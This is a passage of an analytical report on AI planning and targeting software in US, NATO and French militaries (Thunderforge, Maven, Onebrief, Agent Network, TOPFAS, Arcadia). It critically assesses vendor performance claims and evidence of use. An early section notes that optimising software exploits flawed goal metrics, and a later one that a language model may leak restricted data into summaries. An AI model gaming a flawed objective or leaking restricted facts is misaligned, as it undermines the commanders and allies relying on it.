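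A simulation produces many results, and someone has to decide how to combine them into a score. Vidra and colleagues score an option as 0.5 times its effect, minus 0.3 times its cost, minus 0.2 times its risk. The same formula can rank two hypothetical ways of loading the evacuation ships after the earthquake. The ships can tie up at the damaged pier, which makes loading fast, but the pier might collapse. Or they can stay offshore while landing craft bring people out.

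| Option | Effect | Cost | Risk | Score with risk weight 0.2 | Score with risk weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged pier | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | **0.16** | 0.02 |
| Landing craft | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.14 | **0.08** |

The pier ranks first with the original weights, but raising the risk weight to 0.4 makes the landing craft rank first, even though the physical conditions are the same. The two options tie at a risk weight of 0.25, so a small difference of opinion is enough to reverse the recommendation. A planner who sees only "0.16 against 0.14" would not know this. Software should at least show the weights and the point at which the ranking changes.

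The choice of criteria can matter just as much. When Vidra and colleagues scored enemy replies on how well they followed doctrine as well as on quality, their program chose a different reply in 56 per cent of the scenarios.

A bad goal can also push software towards bad plans. A program that searches thousands of options for the highest score will exploit a bad measure more thoroughly than a staff that compares three. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on military decisions, including legal and ethical limits, warns that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat old mistakes about wars of attrition. COA-GPT's StarCraft score rewarded much the same things. The body count in Vietnam was a similar goal, and only 2 per cent of American commanders in a later study cited by Gallitelli considered it an effective measure.

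### From battle management to theatre planning

Some theatre planning resembles what the software did at Nellis. A campaign option also needs enough fuel, ships and aircraft, and software can rule out an impossible one without information about the campaign's purpose. Neither software nor staffs have a quick test of a good theatre plan, so the lack of one is not a fair reason to reject software. If a staff has time to develop only three options, a fourth from a machine may be useful even if nobody adopts it unchanged.

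A war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College offers some evidence that such tools can help at this level. On 12 November 2025, 32 students played the staff of a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific. They had developed their own courses of action, and a language model refereed the game. It calculated losses from tables of missile effectiveness and reported new positions and remaining supplies. The students entered their moves in an Excel table and used a grid of map references, because the model was weak at geography.

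Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) reports nine AI-enabled wargame turns in under three hours, compared with one or two for teams working by hand. That total covers two groups, so each may have completed only four or five. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* puts the average turn at about 20 minutes, including follow-up questions. In the sixth turn, the model found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed.

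The students also had to correct the model, making the enemy deadlier when the model underestimated its missile salvos and changing loss estimates that were too optimistic. Earlier versions with less structured inputs had favoured the Blue side. According to Small Wars Journal, the tool ran hundreds of random trials within each turn, which supposedly made nine turns worth 900. But repeating a trial shows only the effect of chance, and a model that underestimates the enemy's missiles does so in every trial.

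Senior observers judged the plans comparable to those of an experienced theatre headquarters. The article does not say how the observers made this comparison, and its writers include instructors and students who built or used the tool. The war game supports using software to test options at this level, but the students had thought of the options themselves.

Tests at the Army War College, which prepares senior officers for strategic posts, went less well. In a week-long operational war game in May 2025, Scale AI's planning tool Donovan could not reason reliably about geography, and its movement times were guesses rather than calculations. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, concluded that generative AI in its current form was ill-suited to improving senior leaders' strategic thinking. Scale AI did not fix the problems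 because the contract did not pay for further development.

In July 2025 a team on a course for theatre army staff officers asked the AI tool Donovan for a plan early in a war game about the Pacific. The plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources, and the team took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one member replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, say the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. They describe this as anchoring, because the first proposal fixed the direction of the team's thinking. A staff could reduce this risk by writing down its own ideas before looking at the machine's.

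Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Donovan also ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available in late 2026, and a newer system can call a separate program to calculate routes and loads. Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that language models, by design, cannot deal with unprecedented situations. In an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, for example, neither Donovan nor the students mentioned Taiwan, so the exercise is poor evidence of a difference between people and machines. The general claim no longer holds for current models.

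Better models cannot determine what a campaign should achieve. At Nellis, a commander had already stated the intent, and the problem lasted only an hour. In a theatre campaign, a president may want a short war, an ally may want its territory back, and a combatant commander may want to keep forces ready for another crisis. Each would weight these goals differently, and running more simulations cannot show which weighting is correct.

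Allies also create uncertainties that a combat simulation does not contain. Suppose one option scores 0.9 if a neighbouring country opens its airfields and 0.2 if it refuses, while another needs no permission and scores 0.6. The first is better on average only if the chance of agreement is above 57 per cent. Estimating that chance is a matter of diplomatic judgement, and the way an ambassador asks may change it.

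Feedback on plans is also slow. A planner can check within hours whether a strike reached its target, but the August 2002 assumption that 5,000 US troops would remain in Iraq four years later took years to prove wrong. By then, so many other decisions had affected the war that nobody could isolate the effect of the original plan.

The Nellis results are therefore a fair guide to how well software can find workable options in prepared data, including the workable parts of a theatre plan, but they are weak evidence of whether it can choose between campaigns that are all workable. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that secrecy makes the maturity of such systems hard to assess from outside. Scale AI, which sells Donovan and has a commercial interest in promoting these tools, concedes that pilot projects have produced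 too little comparative evidence.

Better evidence would come from giving several experienced staffs the same theatre-level planning problem, some with the software and some without. Officers who did not know which staff wrote each plan could count the violated constraints and missing tasks, and a human opponent could then attack each plan. The officers would probably still disagree about which plan was best. If they recorded how much weight they gave each criterion, the organisers could at least separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about aims.

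## Planning software in use at United States commands

The programs at Nellis and Fort Irwin were experiments, but US commands have also bought planning software for everyday work. Its main benefit is that planners enter a fact once and the software puts it everywhere it belongs in the plan. Some systems also draft text or propose options from the same facts.

### A plan held as linked data

A linked-data plan consists of records rather than the pages of an office file. Each record describes one thing, such as an airport, a ship or a group of evacuees. It has properties, such as a ship's arrival date, and links to other records, such as a link from a runway to the flights that use it. Each time someone opens a map, table, slide or part of the order, the software builds it from these records, so a correction to a record appears everywhere that record is used.

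Palantir, the data company that makes the most widespread of these systems, calls its version the Ontology. Vincent quotes the company's description of it as a layer on top of an organisation's datasets and models that connects them to their real-world counterparts, such as facilities and equipment.

In the earthquake plan, the host government's delay forced the staff to make 25 corrections in seven files. A linked plan could store five facts instead: 8,000 people are waiting, aircraft can carry 1,080 a day, the first flight leaves on 2 June, the ships can carry 2,000 a day, and they arrive on 5 June. If *P* is the number of people in the camp on the previous night, three rules produce each day's figures:

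- People leaving by sea: *S* = the smaller of 2,000 and *P*, once the ships have arrived.
- People leaving by air: *A* = the smaller of 1,080 and *P* − *S*, once flights have started.
- People left in the camp that night: *P* − *S* − *A*.

A planner changes the first flight from 2 June to 4 June, and the software recalculates the rest:

| | 2 June | 3 June | 4 June | 5 June | 6 June | 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
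| Leave by air | 0 | 0 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 0 |
| Leave by sea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 760 |
| In the camp that night | 8,000 | 8,000 | 6,920 | 3,840 | 760 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to the 27,520 rations the camp now needs. The fuel annex and the dates on the slides come from the same table.

Software should not make some corrections automatically. The overflight annex lists permits that a neighbouring government issued for 2 to 5 June, but the last flight now leaves on 6 June. If software changed the date in the annex, it would record a permission that nobody has given. It should leave the permit unchanged and warn the planner that one day of flights falls outside it. Updating the ration figure doesn't deliver food to the camp either, so a plan can be consistent and still be impossible to carry out.

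Free text is another weak point. If a planner has written that the ships arrive three days after the first flight, and the gap has now shrunk to one day, a person or a language model has to find that sentence and rewrite it.

Storing a fact once also changes the pattern of mistakes. If staff make each entry correctly 98 times out of 100, entering 25 figures in separate files leaves at least one wrong about 40 per cent of the time. If one entry feeds all 25, errors occur only 2 per cent of the time, but each one makes all 25 figures wrong. Both methods average half a wrong figure per change. The linked plan is still easier to protect from error, because a second person can check one entry much faster than 25. That check matters more than it did with separate files, since no other file will show a different date if someone mistypes one.

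### Contracts, accounts and finished plans

A contract lets a command obtain software, and a licence or account lets a person log in, but neither means the person uses the software regularly or that a commander has ever approved a plan the staff wrote with it.

According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said new purchasing methods had cut the time to choose a vendor from months to days. But it could still take 18 months to get from a first public announcement to permission to run the software on the department's networks.

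Public accounts of the main systems include contracts and some user numbers, but no count of finished plans:

| System | Main supplier | Headquarters | Documented planning work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Scale AI | Pacific Command and European Command | Assessing courses of action in an exercise |
| Onebrief | Onebrief | Most combatant commands; an Army division | Writing and sharing plans |
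| Maven Smart System | Palantir | All combatant commands | Targeting, status reports, port and contracting work |
| Agent Network | Palantir and Lumbra | Pacific, Southern and European commands | Intended functions only |
| Transportation Command's own tools | Its staff, working in Maven | Transportation Command | Summaries of movements, access restrictions and supplies |

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the system most directly aimed at the joint planning process. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology companies, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. The planned first users were European Command and Indo-Pacific Command, now called Pacific Command. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) notes that the announcement did not include the contract's value.

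Thunderforge combines Scale AI's agents, language models from Scale AI and Microsoft, and Lattice, a data-sharing platform made by the defence company Anduril. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, each agent is meant to criticise a war plan from the viewpoint of a different military field. Their parallel analyses should reveal weaknesses that planners have missed. The finished system would also query internal databases and run the military's own simulations.

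DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* lists the functions the Pentagon wanted. The software should summarise large volumes of information to help with mission analysis. It should war-game courses of action and compare their advantages and risks, as in the fourth and fifth planning steps, and draft the operation plans and orders produced in the seventh. The list does not include devising the courses of action. The Defense Innovation Unit expected the two commands to use the system to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and assess strategy.

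The best-documented use was in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staffs play against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One in May that staff had used online AI tools in the first half of the exercise, in April (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). They planned to add Thunderforge's simulations and course-of-action assessment in the second half, soon after the interview. IEEE Spectrum later reported that the command had tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June and that the project was still at an early stage.

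Bryce Goodman, who led the programme, acknowledged that a language model might write a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A route-planning program would reject such a plan, which is one reason for connecting the model to simulations. Checks are harder to build for less obvious errors, such as choosing a port that is too shallow for the ship.

Progress since then is hard to judge. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's website, still described much of the system in the future tense, writing that agents "will be designed to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight" to test courses of action. By October 2026, promotional material described the technology as deployed at both commands. European Command's planners have not given a public account like Stephenson's, so almost all the evidence of actual use comes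 from the Pacific.

### The "36 per cent faster" figure

Scale AI advertises a time saving of 36 per cent, but its materials differ on what the figure covers. The company's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* applies it to mission analysis, while the advertisement for its e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies it to all strategic and operational planning time.

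Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary promoting the same book, gives the fullest description. It reports that in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work that was at least as good. The summary, Scale AI's website and its advertisement do not identify the organisation, the number of teams, the planning problem, the people who judged quality, or whether the teams used Thunderforge or another Scale AI product. The test has not been published, so the figure remains Scale AI's own claim.

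The difference between the two versions is large. Suppose a staff has 30 hours to plan and spends 10 of them on mission analysis. Cutting all planning time by 36 per cent would save 10.8 hours, while cutting only mission analysis by 36 per cent would save 3.6 hours, or 12 per cent of the total. If "36 per cent faster" means that the teams did mission analysis at 1.36 times the usual speed, they would save only about 2.6 hours, or 9 per cent.

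If the control groups worked in Word and email, some of the gain might come from sharing one set of data rather than from AI. A third set of teams with shared data but no language model would separate the two effects.

In *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI recommends that every major US war game involving AI compare staffs with and without agents. It writes that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve planning speed and the quality of courses of action. If Scale AI had a fully documented trial of its own product, the company would have had good reason to cite it there.

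### Onebrief and the Army's new command software

Onebrief sells a shared workspace where a staff writes its plan together, the most direct replacement for the folder of slides, documents and spreadsheets. According to Axios, most combatant commands had at least some teams working with the company by January 2026. Hammond and Delts are developing another replacement for Office files at the Army Corps of Engineers.

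The Army gives Onebrief a larger role in Next Generation Command and Control, its programme to replace separate command systems with shared data. DVIDS describes the programme as a unified data platform with a real-time view of the battlefield. In *Compressing Army Planning Timelines from Hours to Minutes* (2026), Onebrief says its software has been the planning layer while the 4th Infantry Division expands a prototype from one battalion to the whole division. Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies supply other parts. The Army scheduled a full-division test at Fort Irwin for July 2026, during the same exercise in which it tried COA-GPT. A division is a tactical headquarters, well below a combatant command.

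Plans are meant to pass directly into the systems that units use to carry them out. In the earthquake example, the fuel depot's software would receive "twelve flights a day" from the plan itself, so nobody would have to read the order and retype the number. This would remove one of the places where copies diverge. It would also make approval more important, because a planner who is only trying out six flights a day must not cut the depot's next delivery. The software therefore has to keep drafts separate from the version the commander has approved.

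Onebrief claims on its website that its product cuts the time a task takes by 95 per cent and makes work 20 times as fast, which are equivalent claims. The company also says commands have cut the resources they need for planning exercises by 75 per cent. It does not explain how it arrived at any of these figures.

The brigade at Fort Polk is a rough comparison because it used other tools. Its orders took 23 hours to produce, so a 95 per cent saving would leave 69 minutes, little more than its planners needed just to talk through a plan and get a first draft. Onebrief's figure may therefore be realistic for assembling a brief or a table, but it is implausible for a whole order that officers have to think through and check.

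### Maven's growth beyond targeting

The Maven Smart System has the most users of any of these systems with a published user count. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Palantir is its main supplier. The fullest independent description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a research centre in Washington. Maven combines data from many sources on one map. At Central Command it drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book CSIS cites.

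In targeting, an AI model marks a possible target in satellite images or drone video. A user selects it, and the software compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. This is a small version of developing and comparing courses of action, and the software works at the "propose" degree of automation. Targeting is easier than campaign planning because someone has already decided what the strike should achieve.

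Before Maven, analysts collected this information from several unconnected systems and sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are a founder's impression rather than a measurement, but they explain why other parts of a headquarters wanted the same platform.

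By September 2026 all US combatant commands were using Maven to analyse intelligence and operations data, Defense One reports. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. His office was adding information on the readiness of forces, supply chains and budgets, along with modelling and simulation. The war with Iran had also shown that commands needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of their munitions. Without one, a staff can choose a course of action that works for the first month and then fails for lack of missiles.

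Two Army exercises show Maven's use expanding beyond targeting. The U.S. Army's *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise* describes a three-person team that plans what a force should buy from local suppliers. After about two days of training, the team used Maven for the first time in an exercise, mainly to keep an accurate shared picture of the situation. The Army's *America's Achilles' Heel* describes a deployment exercise in which transport staff used Maven to coordinate West Coast ports while dealing with simulated cyberattacks and poor communications. In both exercises, staff still made the plans themselves and used Maven to follow the situation and coordinate.

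Palantir's documents, which CSIS reviewed, list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's six basic capabilities. Maven Threads lets staff ask questions about documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on the organisation's own data. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on sharing information with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts develop possible courses of action. This evidence does not show how often planners use these functions.

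The language functions also depend on a supplier outside the command. Through the start of the war with Iran, Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude because few models were available on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said replacing Claude took a lot of work because each new model had to fit into protected systems. A command that lost its language model would keep its records, maps and links, but planners who have stopped drafting by hand would notice the loss immediately.

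Linked data solves the copying problem only within the systems that share it. If Onebrief and Maven each have a record for the same damaged runway, someone has to connect the records or correct both. CSIS notes that in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found duplicated work and restrictive data rules in the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its command systems.

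### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people using it can do the work of 2,000. The claim is based on CSET's case study *Building the Tech Coalition*, which describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven with several technology companies in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. CSET found that the corps matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers.

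The corps used about 20 people in its targeting cell, while more than 2,000 staff supported the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS says many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history. The comparison measures how quickly and efficiently a headquarters finds targets and assigns weapons to them. It does not cover mission analysis, developing a campaign or writing an operation plan.

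Even for targeting, comparing 20 people with 2,000 favors Maven, because the 20 were in an exercise and the 2,000 were fighting a war. Computers, sensors and communications also improved in the 20 years between the two, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference. It is also unclear whether the 20 include everyone who prepared the data or kept the software running, while the 2003 figure may include people in those roles.

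The result is good evidence that shared data can sharply reduce the staff needed for a repetitive task with a clear output. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco used it as the model for their proposals on air planning and ammunition supply, but nobody has repeated the comparison with a planning staff.

### Maven's users and its money

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimated in 2026 that it had reached roughly 80,000, based on a claim by Palantir, its supplier, that the number of users doubles every six months. Moving the starting date by a few months would change the estimate considerably. The same growth rate would give 160,000 users by November 2026, but nobody has reported a count that high.

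It is also unclear what makes someone a user. The Marine Corps has opened Maven accounts to personnel at every level, according to The Vanguard USA, and some of them may log in only once. An intelligence analyst who marks vehicles on a video counts the same as a planner who builds a deployment schedule. A better measure of use in planning would be the number of plans that staffs kept in the system from mission analysis to the commander's approval. Software that records every change could supply that number with little extra work.

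Contract and budget figures are easier to find but are even weaker evidence of use. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, but that is the most the Pentagon may spend, and actual spending may be lower. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for fiscal 2027, but this sum also covers the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle management system.

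Stanley told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that he would rather license software than own it, because the supplier then keeps improving it, Defense One reports. In August, Feinberg issued another memo, "Funding Palantir". Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, reports that officials that week were unwilling to answer all the questions it raised.

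### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes as an effort to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven. Stanley's office runs the project with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and Lumbra, a newer company, supplies software that coordinates the agents.

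According to the Pentagon's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". They do not select or strike targets by themselves. The announcement is mainly about targeting, but MeriTalk reports that the department also intends the agents to support operational planning.

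In the earthquake example, such an agent might detect a new report of cracks in the runway, look up which flights use the runway, and suggest sending for the ships. "Within seconds" would cover only the time until the suggestion appears. An engineer would still need time to confirm the cracks, and the commander would still need time to decide whether to move two ships from another task.

The announcement includes a promise of testing and operational evaluation but no results, number of users or example of a plan. There is good evidence of who is building Agent Network and for whom, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

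Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commands new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported doubts about such tools. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so it must fail at tasks that need more. That limit matters less for an agent that can use other software. For example, the agent can pass an airlift schedule to an optimisation program, but it must still describe the problem correctly.

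Many offices were enthusiastically building their own agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme said that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If two offices' agents monitor the same runway under different rules, a commander may receive conflicting options and have no simple way to tell which agent is out of date.

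### Transportation Command in the war with Iran

The most detailed account of this software in a real operation comes from Transportation Command. It had begun using Maven by May 2025, when Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reported that the commander, General Randall Reed, and the operations directorate had pushed for it. The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its war with Iran, in February 2026.

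The command's analysts normally worked in a different building and received requests by email. On the operations floor, they could follow troop movements and Iranian counterattacks on the same screens as everyone else. Operators brought them problems, and they had 24 hours to produce a first working version, which they then improved using feedback. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that they built roughly 33 applications in the first two weeks.

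They could work this fast partly because Maven already contained the data. An application that counts late aircraft is quick to build if every flight already has a record of its planned and actual arrival times. If those times are in spreadsheets at a dozen bases, collecting them takes longer than writing the program.

The command's political adviser was receiving hundreds of pages of State Department cables. One tool searched them for news that could affect transport, such as limits on using bases or flying over a country. In planning terms, it kept part of a running estimate up to date and found constraints for mission analysis. The risk is that a relevant cable may go unread if the tool misses it.

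Other tools combined data on munitions use to predict demand, and filled gaps in information about fuel and the condition of aircraft and vessels. The command has kept many other details classified.

The Vanguard USA reports in its summary of Samuelson's remarks that about half of the 33 tools were still in use at the time of the interview in late October, about eight months after the start of the war. The others did not necessarily fail, because a tool may be built in a day for a question that matters for only a week. A tool still in use may have one regular user or several hundred.

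Transportation Command also began sharing its data with Central Command, which was running the war, through links on the Central Command commander's dashboard. Staff had previously sent slides and emails. A link opens the current data, so staff have one less round of copying to do between the two headquarters. Central Command officers still need to know when the data was last updated, because a feed that stopped updating overnight can look the same as one on which nothing has happened.

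In April, Reed told DefenseScoop (2026) that information technology and "smart" systems were helping the command track its operations. But The Vanguard USA looked for a second independent report of Samuelson's 33 applications and did not find one.

The example closest to planning came after Spain blocked access early in the operation. Samuelson said the command used AI agents to assess airfields, according to a July report in Air & Space Forces Magazine cited by The Vanguard USA. Software can quickly compare runway lengths, fuel stocks and parking space at dozens of alternative airfields, but the political adviser has to judge whether another government will let the aircraft land.

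## Planning software in NATO, China and other militaries

NATO had a planning tool that stored plans as linked data years before the Pentagon founded Project Maven, but at least some NATO staffs have made little use of the tool. The alliance has now bought Maven too. France is trying out its own system, and China's military has asked suppliers for many kinds of decision-support software. As in the United States, there is far more evidence that these militaries have bought or requested planning software than that their staffs have written plans with it.

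### How NATO plans

NATO plans on behalf of 32 governments. Their representatives on the North Atlantic Council task Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), the alliance's strategic headquarters in Belgium. SHAPE assesses the crisis and develops military options. After the political leaders choose one, a joint force command, such as the one in Naples, plans the campaign, and land, sea and air headquarters plan for their own forces. Each level sends its plan to the level above, which approves the plans it receives and combines them.

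NATO's detailed planning procedure is in the Comprehensive Operations Planning Directive, a manual from Allied Command Operations. The directive draws on the *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which divides planning into seven activities much like the seven US steps. The main difference is how many governments and headquarters have to agree. Under the doctrine, a joint force command has only one opportunity to influence the choice of military option, when it advises the strategic commander. Its planners may discover that a port is too shallow for the ships only after the governments have chosen an option that needs the port.

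According to the handbook of CIMIC-COE, NATO's centre for civil-military cooperation, headquarters above corps level typically follow the directive, while units up to corps level use a separate manual, APP-28. Some countries also keep their own planning processes. A plan may therefore have to change format as it passes to lower headquarters.

### TOPFAS, NATO's own planning tool

NATO has had planning software called TOPFAS in the field since 2001. Its developer, a NATO agency, started again from scratch in 2005 and tried out the new version with the NATO force in Afghanistan the following year. The agency's brochure, NC3A's *Tools for Operations Planning Functional Area Services* (2010), describes three connected tools:

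- The Systems Analysis Tool shows the situation as a network of people, places and organisations that influence one another. It can rank them by how central they are. In the earthquake plan, the runway would rank high because flights, fuel deliveries and patients all depend on it, but only if a planner had entered those links.
- The Operations Planning Tool lays out courses of action by cause, place, time and resources.
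- The Campaign Analysis Tool compares progress with the plan.

A record that a planner creates in one TOPFAS tool is available in the others. TOPFAS could also fill in all the major planning documents in Word and export briefings to PowerPoint, so that planners could focus on the substance. It could store information, perform calculations and do limited drafting long before language models could write an order.

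TOPFAS did not make Office unnecessary. In a specification for upgrading it, NATO (2023) asked for an Office add-in, a tool for managing slides, and the ability to copy text and tables to and from Office programs. These features are convenient, but a table pasted into Word is again a separate copy of the data in TOPFAS.

### How far NATO staffs use it

The best evidence of use comes from the SHAPE branch that works out how civilians, public services and local authorities affect a plan. *Advancing NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability* (De Martin, Narain and D'Amato, 2025) reports that during the exercise Steadfast Deterrence in May 2025, the branch underused TOPFAS because its staff had too little training and had to answer questions quickly. The branch was already moving to Maven. Its only comprehensive database covered cultural property, such as monuments that forces should protect.

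The branch's main difficulty was a shortage of people, which better software would not have solved. The branch attended 30 of the 45 regular staff meetings. NATO's planning process required it to help with the initial appreciation of the situation, then with mission analysis and courses of action, but it had enough staff only for the initial appreciation.

Only eight people from this exercise answered the survey, and the plans branch may use TOPFAS much more. NATO's specification requires the software to log every action, including each time someone reads a record, so NATO could measure how much the software is used, but no count is public.

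De Martin and colleagues also observed a tactical exercise in Germany with about 300 participants from 22 countries. The division could receive brigade reports in three different templates, which slowed its assessment. Two brigades built a shared database in Excel. SitaWare, a battle management program, worked well for sharing map data but was inadequate as a database. One officer saw the lack of a standard as an advantage because it let the brigades try different methods.

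In 2025 NATO introduced Microsoft 365 applications across its command structure. JALLC, the alliance's lessons-learned centre, studied how staffs used them and recommended common guidelines, but the full report is classified.

### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO completed its purchase of Maven in March 2025. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the process took six months and involved no competing supplier. A SHAPE representative said nine NATO countries already used the software. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), Allied Command Operations expected to start using it within 30 days of the April announcement.

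The system was technically complete in June 2026, and NATO's security board approved it for the alliance's classified network. By then its team of eight had connected 15 other systems to it, and there were nearly 50 new applications, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, the programme's director, Colonel Arnel David, put the number of users at more than 10,000. As with the American version, this figure does not show how many users plan operations.

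NATO listed planning among the purposes of its Maven purchase, along with targeting and combining intelligence. The most specific published example of the system's use, however, is in running an exercise. In Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the centre's commander says that Maven automated scripting and the responses of opposing forces during Steadfast Deterrence 2026. Those tasks belong to the people who write the exercise's events and play the enemy, not to the staff whose planning it tests. Allied Command Transformation, NATO's other strategic command, reports that a training centre also plans to generate exercise material with Maven in 2027. NATO's Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that the alliance is at an early stage of understanding what the system can do for it.

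A newer NATO tool, NMAD, combines operational plans with incoming reports for the alliance's maritime command. Allied Command Transformation says it supports operational planning, but the functions it lists are mainly for situational awareness, that is, knowing where ships are and what is happening around them.

### The 2026 challenge

In 2026 NATO also looked for software to add to Maven. Its innovation accelerator, DIANA, asked companies for nearly finished products that would speed up planning, simulation and war-gaming. It received 425 applications and chose ten firms. NATO DIANA (2026) named Onebrief among them and promised each firm €100,000.

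The money pays for a demonstration, including rented cloud computing. *DIANA's Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge* sets out two overlapping stages within six months. In the first, the firms agree on uses with NATO commands and find out what security approval they would need. In the second, they connect their products to a cloud environment that simulates platforms such as Maven. NATO commands were due to assess the results by December 2026, and successful firms could receive further contracts without another competition.

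David described the ten prototypes as integrated into Maven, but under these terms the firms demonstrate them in a simulated environment. A successful demonstration would show that a product can exchange data with a similar platform, but not that a multinational staff can use the product on a classified network, where most of the obstacles are.

### France's alternative to Maven

Several allies are uneasy about depending on an American supplier. AFCEA reports that the Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir's software within two years. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, calls France's Arcadia system "our response to Maven". Euronews (2026) lists Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus among the companies that helped develop it.

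In *France is testing non-US AI for military planning*, Aliyeva describes Arcadia as a combat planning system based on a language model named after Napoleon's chief of staff, Berthier. In June 2026 the French Army took Arcadia to a NATO exercise in Poland that tests whether allies' systems work together. It had already tried the system in the exercises Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, according to a Defense News report reposted by UNDEF, Argentina's defence university.

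Orion 26 would have been a good opportunity to measure Arcadia's value because, according to Janes, it began with an operational planning phase that ran from October 2025 to January 2026. So far, the public evidence consists of trials, with no planning times or ratings of the plans. Arcadia may well help a headquarters plan, but it is safer to count it as a command system under test.

David responds to concerns about dependence on Palantir by saying that NATO owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. This protects the data, but NATO would still have to find and connect a replacement if Palantir stopped supplying new versions. The Pentagon had to do a lot of work to replace just one language model in its own Maven system.

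### Why planning among allies is harder to automate

When allies plan together, each country decides who may see the information it supplies and what they may do with it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Maven team, gave SIGNAL Media the example of a commercial image that a country marks "not for targeting". Maven can attach this rule to the image so that the image never appears in the targeting tools. Previously, NATO relied on people not to forward such an image.

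Such rules are cruder when applied to files, because NATO's specification requires every file exported from TOPFAS to carry the highest classification and the tightest release rule of anything in it. If a plan contains a thousand facts that all 32 members may see and one that only three may see, only those three may receive the file. If one fact is for France, Germany and Britain and another is for Germany and Poland, only Germany may read a file that contains both.

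Marking each record separately avoids this, but then planners see different versions of the same plan. Suppose three countries provide the twelve daily flights for the earthquake evacuation. Country A provides six, B four and C two, and C has released its figure only to A. The air-only option then looks like this:

| Planner's country | Flights visible | People moved per day | Last civilians leave |
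|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 12 | 1,080 | Day 9 |
| B | 10 | 900 | Day 10 |

Each result is correct for the data that the planner is allowed to see. The software could warn B's planner that the total is incomplete, but the warning would reveal that another country has more aircraft. A language model adds another risk, because it may repeat a restricted fact in an unrestricted summary. The safest method is to give the model only the records that every reader of the summary is allowed to see.

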